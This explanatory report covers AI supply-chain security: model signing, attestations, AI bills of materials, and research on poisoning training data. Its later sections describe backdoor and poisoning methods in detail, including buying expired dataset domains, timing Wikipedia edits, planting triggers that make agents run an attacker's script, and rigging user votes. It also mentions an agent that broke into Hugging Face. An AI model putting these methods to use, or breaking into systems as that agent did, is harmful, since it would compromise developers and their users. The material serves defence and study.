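A company can instead use a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a named organisation. The shop then has to trust the authority and the company's care with its private key. It also needs a genuine copy of the certificate it checks against. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. The shop should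 save the certificate in advance and compare it with a copy from another source.

Sigstore lets publishers sign models without keeping a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model and discards the key. A public log records the signature and the certificate, so anyone can later confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

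To verify the model, the shop specifies the account and the login service it expects. For IBM's Granite models, these are an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The shop has to trust the login service, Sigstore's certificate authority and the log. It also has to trust that nobody else was using the account. The log allows a company to detect a rogue insider releasing models in its name, but only if someone at the company checks it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection by claiming that the log prevents such releases.

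The ten-minute limit itself recently failed. In Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published in December 2026, the security company describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled a signature method called Ed25519. A verifier accepts an Ed25519 signature if

S·B = R + h·A

Here A is the public key, B is a fixed point on a curve, and R and S are the two halves of the signature. The value h is a hash that depends on the message, so a signature is normally valid for only one message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero. With that key, h·A is always zero, so the equation becomes S·B = R and one signature is valid for every message.

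An attacker who stole a single login token could have obtained a certificate for this key and kept signing in the victim's name indefinitely. The timestamp didn't prevent this because it covers the signature, which never changed. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. Anyone who verifies signatures with older software should update it.

More generally, the mathematics behind many signatures may be weaker than cryptographers thought. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). They did not name the affected methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

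Publishers may eventually have to sign their models again with newer, quantum-resistant methods, which the companies say are unaffected. Mozilla understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. If it affects only public-key systems, the shop's own list of hashes will remain useful, because comparing hashes doesn't involve a public key.

### Attestations about how a model was made

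An OMS signature supports only the claim that a particular publisher signed these exact files. Attestations can record other claims in the same tamper-evident way. CoSAI describes two other types of claim, one about how a model was made and from which inputs, and one about its properties, such as its score on a test.

in-toto is a system for checking attestations about each step of a pipeline. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that the project's owner first signs a "layout", which lists the steps, who may perform each one and how their inputs and outputs must connect. Whoever performs a step then signs a "link" that records the hashes of what went in and what came out.

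The shop's layout could have four steps: clean the support tickets, fine-tune the model, convert the file and release it. One rule would require the tickets used for fine-tuning to match those produced by the cleaning step. If someone added false tickets between these steps, the hashes would differ and the check would fail. Verification would not detect false tickets that were present before cleaning and survived it, because every link would still be valid.

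Nesbitt's best example is the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program. The attacker was a trusted maintainer who put the backdoor in the release archive but not in the public source code. Requiring the archive to match the source code would have exposed the backdoor.

An intruder who controls the machine that performs a step can sign a false link. To counter this, in-toto can have two independent parties perform the step and require their outputs to match. As with reproducible builds, this works for converting a file but not for training a model.

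SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines that developers can adopt in stages. At the lowest build level, the developer only has to supply a record of how the software was built. A typical record names the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built it. At higher levels, a hosted build service signs the record and protects the signing key from the build. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google is extending this approach to AI, where the record must also cover the training data.

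Attestations are useful only if someone acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before an organisation uses it. The gate checks for signed claims about training, including the data, code, software versions, settings and processor type. It also checks for claims about the release, such as the file format, whether the model includes custom code, and scan results. It then allows the item, blocks it or quarantines it for human review.

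Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the model then tries to contact an outside server during an isolated trial run, the gate can block it.

The four-page paper is a proposal and reports no test results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would measure how many steps of each attack trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless items is just as important. Few models come with signed claims, so a strict gate would send most models to a person for review. AIBOMGen, a tool that generates signed records during training, could help supply the missing claims.

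### How many models are signed

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a badge. The examples in its announcement include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model is evidence that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but a user who wants to know whether they match Meta's original still has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files with Meta's.

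OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but the work it describes there is an experiment with a prototype. The prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account. Signing at upload is easy for publishers, but it doesn't reveal tampering between training and upload.

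It also makes the hub responsible for verifying the signer's identity. An intruder who controlled the hub's login system could sign models as any user, although the public log would record the false signatures. The risk is realistic, because the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July found a key that let it issue valid login tokens for one of the company's internal clusters.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each set of changes with GPG, an older signing tool. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Chaudhuri and colleagues think publishers avoid GPG because managing the keys takes effort and is easy to get wrong. Users also couldn't check the signatures independently. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish publishers' public keys, so the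 researchers had to rely on the site's display of whether a signature was valid. An intruder who controlled the site could alter that display.

The 0.21% figure is a poor guide to late 2026 because it is over three years old and predates OMS. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have built OMS into its upload process since then. Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 mentioned such an integration only as a possibility. In September 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* described the hub's security in terms of scanning for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed credentials. Publishers can still add an OMS signature to their repositories as an ordinary file.

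Even where signatures are common, users' software often doesn't check them. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular installation tools would detect malicious code that a fake repository had added to legitimate packages. Only the tool for the Go programming language verified signatures by default. Six others could do so after extra configuration. Nine had missing or incomplete verification, including pip, the standard installer for Python. The remaining nine had no signatures to check. Model signatures could also go unchecked if the programs that load models don't verify them automatically.

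The shop can benefit from signing without waiting for anyone else. It can sign its fine-tuned model as soon as training ends and have its servers verify the signature each time they load the model. If someone then broke into the storage account and altered the weights, the assistant would fail to start, which the staff would notice, instead of giving altered answers without their knowledge.

### What a valid signature doesn't show

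A signature does not show that a model is safe. CertiK's hardware-dependent backdoor, for example, would pass verification on every machine. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can sign a claim about a test score, but the signature shows only who made the claim. Someone has to rerun the test to check the score.

A signature also does not show that the training data was clean. Signing a dataset helps protect it only against later changes, so Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* is only partly right to list data poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent.

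The signer may also have been compromised, as LiteLLM was in October. Ultralytics, which makes software for recognising objects in images, was compromised in December 2024. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious Ultralytics releases came from the project's own release process and had valid attestations.

Signing also gives less protection to people who use modified models, which the shop may do. When a hobbyist compresses a laboratory's model, the weights file changes, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches it. The hobbyist can sign the new version, but the shop then has to trust the hobbyist. CoSAI suggests linking the signatures, so that each new version comes with a signed record of the model it was made from. Someone else could then repeat the compression and compare hashes, provided the compression gives the same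 result every time.

The shop has no model files to verify when it sends questions to its inference provider. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that Sigstore covers stored model files but not the answers a model gives. Sharif knows of no system in commercial use that signs each answer to show which model produced it. If the provider switched to a cheaper model, the shop could only look for changes in the answers.

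### Whether signing makes publishers accountable

Advocates of signing reply that it was never meant to prove a model is good. CoSAI argues that a signature ties each claim to whoever made it, so users can stop trusting a publisher whose claims turn out to be false. Anyone who wants to tamper with a signed model unnoticed has to compromise the signing process as well as the files.

The Ultralytics attack supports part of this argument. After the first malicious releases, the attacker used a stolen token to upload more, which had no attestations. Investigators could therefore distinguish releases that had come through the project's own process from those that had bypassed it. The attestations didn't stop the attack, but they helped show how the attacker had got in.

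Accountability works best for publishers with a reputation to lose. IBM's reputation would suffer if it signed a model with a backdoor, but an anonymous attacker can open a new account, as the attacker behind the ARTEX models did within hours. The shop should decide whose signatures it will accept before it looks for a model. A badge showing only that somebody signed the files would have made Mir2k's models look more trustworthy than they were.

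CoSAI overstates two of its claims. One is that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature could help a laboratory show that someone else altered its model after release. But if the model was already faulty when the laboratory signed it, the signature is good evidence that the faulty model came from the laboratory.

CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature, reject unsigned files and know from a source other than the hub whose signature to expect. In July, signing would have let such users check their downloads on the first day, instead of waiting 11 days for Hugging Face to report that it had found no sign of tampering.

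## The AI bill of materials: keeping an inventory of models and data

Before the furniture shop can check a signature or a hash, it has to know which files it is using. Suppose a laboratory announces that one version of its model contains a backdoor. The shop's staff need to know whether they downloaded that version, what they trained from it, and whether they are now using any of the resulting models to answer customers. They can find out in minutes if they have a current inventory. Otherwise, they have to search servers and laptops and question colleagues, and they may still miss a developer who used the model last spring to write sample answers for the training data.

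Staff face the same problem when a warning concerns a dataset or a prompt. If the assistant began promising refunds to everyone on Tuesday, they need to know which version of the system prompt it was using that day. The inventory needs to record versions as well as names, because the files behind a name can change, as happened with the Mir2k models.

A good inventory also lets staff ignore warnings that don't concern them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for lists complete enough that readers can conclude a fault doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't listed.

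### What an AI version adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a program. It gives details of each component, such as its name, version, producer, licence and hash, and shows which other components it depends on. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and data. For the shop's model, it would add the base model, the fine-tuning history, the datasets and their sources, the licences, the evaluation results, and the hashes of the weights and data.

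The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard.

| | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Separate items joined by typed links | A list of components, with details nested inside each |
| Facts about a model | Field of use, type of model, limitations, energy use, compliance with standards | Identifiers, architecture, datasets, test results, limitations, prompt templates |
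| Facts about a dataset | Type, size, collection method, preparation | Source, selection, collection method, preparation |

SPDX's typed links suit long chains of models and datasets from many organisations, because a program can follow every "trained on" link in turn. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 types of relationship in the draft of the next version, up from 59. CycloneDX is probably easier for the shop, since one short file can describe the whole assistant. A simplified entry might look like this:

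```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "support-model", "version": "4",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..."}],
      "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
      "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
          "version": "ef3c5c9..." }]},
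      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {"datasets": [{"ref": "tickets-6"}]},
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {"performanceMetrics": [
          {"type": "refund test accuracy", "value": "0.94"}]}}},
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "tickets-6",
      "name": "support-tickets", "version": "6",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b20a..."}] },
    { "type": "file",
      "name": "system-prompt", "version": "12",
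      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51fd..."}] }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" line names the base model and its exact version, which addresses the laboratory's warning. The "ref" line links the weights to one version of the tickets. Models rarely have ordinary version numbers, so OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses the commit hash, the identifier a hub gives to each set of changes. If a repository offers several compressed copies of a model, the entry should also name the file the shop downloaded.

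### What governments had asked for by late 2026

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum contents of an AIBOM, with 50 elements in seven groups. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its Italian counterpart led the work, which followed BSI's outline from the previous summer, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

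| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory itself | 10 | Author, signature, date |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, hash, training method, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to attack, uptime |

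No element covers the system prompt, although changing the prompt can alter an assistant's behaviour as much as changing the model. Ordinary test scores, such as those from the shop's refund test, have no element either. The working group considered an element for how much a system can do without human approval, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could cause, but left it out, partly because countries may cover this in their safety rules.

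CISA and 17 partner organisations, including the BSI, published their document in July 2026. It replaces a US list from 2021 and covers all software, including AI. It calls for a new SBOM with every release, listing all direct and indirect dependencies. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. The shop's entry for its inference provider might therefore list the model's training data as "withheld by the provider".

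CISA adds no elements specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 list. It lets authors leave out files that aren't code, though they may include configuration files that affect security. A company could therefore follow both documents and have no record of its system prompt. The shop's entry records the prompt by including it as an ordinary file, which takes almost no extra work.

Neither document is binding. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the G7 list with similar duties in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

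### How flagged models spread

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most of the flags that the researchers examined closely concerned files that can run code when loaded. To trace where else the models go, the researchers then checked which of the matching projects also publish packages, followed the "base model" tags on Hugging Face, and looked for the models' names in the site's apps, called Spaces.

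| Route | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuning | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Apps | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

A small text classifier called distilbert-student, with over 655,000 downloads, spread by all four routes. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, uses it in a plugin and publishes container images built from the same code. Someone who installs one of these images could be relying on a flagged model without having heard of it.

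A derived model doesn't always inherit its parent's flaw. Malicious pickle code runs when a developer loads the parent, but saving the fine-tuned model normally writes a new file without that code. In that case, the developer who fine-tuned the model is at greater risk than the people who download the result. But a backdoor in the weights or architecture can survive fine-tuning. Of the 419 derived models, 43 were themselves flagged.

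The links are hard to see because each kind of record covers only part of the route. Hugging Face shows its warning on the model's page, but the warning does not appear in a container image or app that includes the model. The base-model tags are voluntary, so the count of 419 is almost certainly too low.

It is also hard to identify which model a single program uses. In the simplest cases, the developer passes the model's name directly to the function that loads it. Other developers store the name in a variable, pass it through a function of their own, or choose between models with an "if" statement. Programs also often download the model first and then give the loader only the path to a folder, so a reviewer who looks at the loading step has to trace the code backwards to find out which model it is.

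Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the code would expose developers to the flaws. They found 554 relevant loading steps in the frameworks they examined and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flaw. That probably overstates the danger, because they counted PyTorch code as unprotected if it didn't specify the weights-only loader, which recent versions use by default. Some of the 553 are therefore safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch. A flag can also be a false alarm, as with the harmless files marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face.

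Even so, the study is a good argument for recording the parent model in a machine-readable form. If the 24 derived models, the container images and the Spaces each had an AIBOM that named distilbert-student, one search would find them all.

### Filling in the inventory automatically

The usual objection to inventories is that people fill them in by hand, so the entries are incomplete and nobody can verify them. Model cards already have these problems. A model card is a page for human readers that explains what a model is for, how its publisher tested it and where it fails. A data card describes a dataset, including who collected it, how they cleaned it and what personal information it contains. An AIBOM can include facts from both, but it will lack anything the publisher left out.

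Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how far automation gets with existing cards. They ran OWASP's free AIBOM generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator reads a model's page and settings, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100:

score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ fields possible) × weight

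It adds up five categories. Required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model carry a weight of 20 each, the model card 30 and external links 10. P is a penalty for missing important fields. With a 5% penalty, the average results in the five categories give

0.95 × (20 + 8 + 16.4 + 5.9 + 6.8) ≈ 54

which is also the mean score that Erfan and colleagues report. It sounds like half marks, but the worst model scored 46.6 and the best only 68.7. Every file earns the first 20 points because the generator itself fills in the required fields, such as the name of the format. On this scale, 54 is close to the bottom.

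The generator found a licence for 73% of the models, a dataset for 39% and technical limitations for 17%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. The fields the researchers counted don't include the parent model, so a file could score well without helping to trace a backdoor.

Some of the gaps were probably caused by the generator. It found no statement of intended use for any model, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had written one. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. The low figure for datasets is easier to believe, since the generator found datasets for tens of thousands of other models. Publishers who linked a research paper named a dataset 65% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't.

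A second approach is to record the facts while training happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service built at Ghent University that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The service downloads them to an isolated container, runs the training itself and records the software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the hashes in a signed in-toto record, and writes and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the service's public key can check the signatures, or submit a file to learn whether it is the one the service used.

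This gives stronger evidence than a model card, because the developer doesn't write the record. If a developer trained on one dataset and claimed to have used another, the hash would show that the claim was false. However, an intruder who took over the service or stole its signing key could produce false records that passed every check. The service also doesn't vet the content of the data, so it rejects malformed files but would accept poisoned tickets in the right format.

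Writing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds however long the training lasted, which added 3% to a 13-second run and less than 0.2% to one of almost four minutes. The tests used small models on a single machine, and hashing takes longer for bigger files. At the speed assumed earlier, hashing the shop's 15-gigabyte model before and after training would take about a minute, which is still very little compared with hours of fine-tuning.

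The larger drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the service, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow library, so the shop could not use it to fine-tune its language model. AICert, a related system, supports fine-tuning in a fixed container and uses a security chip to prove which software was running. However, it produces its own type of proof file instead of a standard AIBOM.

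The shop can copy the main idea without either system. Its training script can hash the tickets, the base model and the new weights, and write the AIBOM as its last step, so nobody has to remember to fill in the fields. Outsiders would have to trust that the shop's record is accurate, but the shop mostly needs it for itself.

### Keeping the inventory current and using it

A second objection is that inventories go out of date. CISA's rule that each release needs a new SBOM works for ordinary software, but an AI system can change without a new release, such as when a member of staff corrects 500 tickets or edits the system prompt. The shop should create a new entry whenever the data, the prompt or the weights change, and its deployment software should block any file whose hash isn't in the inventory. If nobody has updated the inventory, the new version can't go live, and somebody will notice.

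People or software also have to read the inventory. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with SBOMs. The G7 working group concedes that an inventory does not improve security enough by itself, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This is easy for Python packages because free tools compare a project's dependencies with published warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature. Until they exist, the shop could run a short daily script that looks up each inventoried model on Hugging Face and reports any new warning or removal.

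### Restoring an earlier version

Version control software such as git, which keeps every earlier version of a file, suits system prompts well because they are short texts. Datasets and weights are usually too large, so the shop can save each version in storage that nobody can overwrite and keep only its hash and location in git. It can then record which versions ran together:

| Release | In use from | Tickets | Weights | System prompt |
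|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 February | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 14 April | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 2 June | 6 | 4 | 12 |

In July, the labelling contractor reports that an intruder altered the files it delivered for version 6 of the tickets. Releases B and C both used weights trained on those files, so release A is the last known good release. Going back one release, from C to B, would leave the bad weights in place.

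The staff should restore prompt 9 along with weights 3, because prompt 12 was written for different weights and nobody has tested it with weights 3. The staff should not restore February's gateway package, because it may have flaws that the project has since repaired. The restored assistant will therefore combine an old model with new software, and it needs testing before customers use it. Rehearsing the restoration once or twice a year would show whether the saved files still load and how long it takes.

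### Disposal

The inventory is just as useful when the shop retires a model, because it can list every copy, whether it is on the servers, in backups, in a private repository on the hub, or on the contractor's machines. Deleting only the copy in use would leave the others for a thief to find. The staff should also revoke any credentials that served only the retired system and ask the inference provider to delete the conversations it holds.

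Deleting old data conflicts with keeping known good states to go back to, since every saved version of the tickets contains customers' names and complaints. The shop should set a date after which it will no longer go back to a release, and delete that release's tickets and weights then. Backups make this harder, because old files are often mixed with others that the shop has to keep. If the shop encrypts each version with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy of the version unreadable at once.

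The shop should keep a model's inventory entry after deleting the model's files. A laboratory may discover a backdoor two years after the shop stopped using the model, and the shop would still want to know which customers had talked to that model.

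## Poisoned training data and user feedback

An inventory records which support tickets went into the furniture shop's model, but not whether they were written in good faith. ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into a training set to compromise how the system performs or behaves. A poisoned dataset can be safe to open, because the harm comes from training on it. By contrast, the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July used a dataset to attack the machine that opened it.

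### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, but most of them assumed that the attacker could change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could do that.

One poisoning attack depends on how people share large image datasets. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and it doesn't include the images. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after LAION compiled the list. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy them. The buyer controls every image downloaded from the domain, but not the captions. This is called split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who download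 from it see different content at the same address.

In 2023, an attacker could spend no more than $60 a year on domains and control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of an image. They tested the effect on their own machines by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%) and training an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A similar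 attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, and the software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach a particular article:

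copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (previous copy time − start of previous snapshot)

If the software copied an article nine hours into the last snapshot and the next snapshot starts at midnight, the attacker would edit the article shortly before nine in the morning. Estimates of the copying time were usually right to within about half an hour. An editor may reverse the change soon afterwards, but the snapshot will still contain it.

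Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They accept that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker with one target, such as a company or a medicine, needs to edit only a few articles.

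### Why 250 documents can be enough

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, and most of its text comes from the web. Earlier research on poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. This made attacks on large models seem difficult, because even 0.1% of a large training set is a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

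The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every configuration three times, which produced 72 models.

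The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create one, but 250 produced a rise of more than 200 in models of every size tested.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. The table compares the fixed count of 250 documents with the number of documents of that length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training text.

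| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Documents that worked | Their share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,143 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,810 | 250 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,333 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,762 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The same 250 documents poisoned both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. One possible explanation for the result is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data.

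The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more to the furniture shop. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed, so the shop can't protect itself by adding more clean tickets. The shop also depends on a contractor to label its tickets. The breach at Mercor exposed data, but an intruder at such a supplier could also add poisoned examples.

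For attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, the percentage of text that is poisoned is still the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this kind of damage grows with that percentage.

The 250-document result is also narrow. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

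### Later experiments with agents and web comments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful planted behaviour, which was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models further, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer.

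They tried two triggers. One was an odd string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Normal requests at Anthropic could easily include such a path, so the attacker would have nothing more to do.

The agent had 32 attempts at each task, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the attacker's command. The largest model's success rate by this measure was 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the odd string, while the smallest model's rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. A single attempt would succeed less often. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

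The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software change, rather than showing an assistant obeying the trigger. With the file-path trigger, documents that imitated conversations succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the largest model.

The 0.1% dose amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also did one training run with only 2,500, and the odd string then worked on just 1.4% of tasks. The gibberish backdoor had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, 250. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the number needed probably varies between attacks, and harder behaviours seem to need more poison. However, both triggers worked more often as model size increased, so results from these small models may understate the risk to large ones.

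An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined one route open to almost anyone, the comment sections of websites. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, swapped existing comments for their own text, and ran the pages through the published filters of a real training set. They estimated the chance of success on a random page by multiplying three rates:

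0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the pages where they survived passed the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker could skip them and try only about 6,300 pages with comments, if all of them accepted the post. Spam protection would raise the number, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

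The planted comments favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At a dose of 0.1%, they raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the agent backdoor was stronger in them. The poisoned data may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each brand pairing, while the agent experiment used a very large, varied set of documents tied to a trigger that did not appear in clean training.

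### Steering a model with votes

The furniture shop's customers can't edit its training data, but the shop trains on the conversations they rate highly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studies an attacker who can only send messages and vote on the replies.

The model writes the replies and would rarely make the false claim the attacker wants by itself, so the attacker asks it to flip a coin and give one of two answers. At the shop, one answer might be the real refund policy and the other a promise to refund every late delivery in full. The attacker upvotes the promise whenever it comes up and downvotes the real policy. When the shop trains on these votes, the model learns to prefer the promise, even in conversations that never mention a coin.

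In a simulation with a seven-billion-weight model, 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious and promoted false facts about an invented animal. After training, the model chose the false answer in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before. The figure was 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the coin-flip request. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time when 100 malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones.

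The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under a second training method as comparable, but their figures for it are only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

Insecure code was the exception. After 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programs disabled the check on the identity of the website they contacted. The researchers suggest that the model could already write such code and only had to be made more likely to do so, whereas an invented fact has to displace what the model has learned. If so, an attacker would find it easier to make the shop's assistant too generous with refunds than to make it describe a sofa that doesn't exist.

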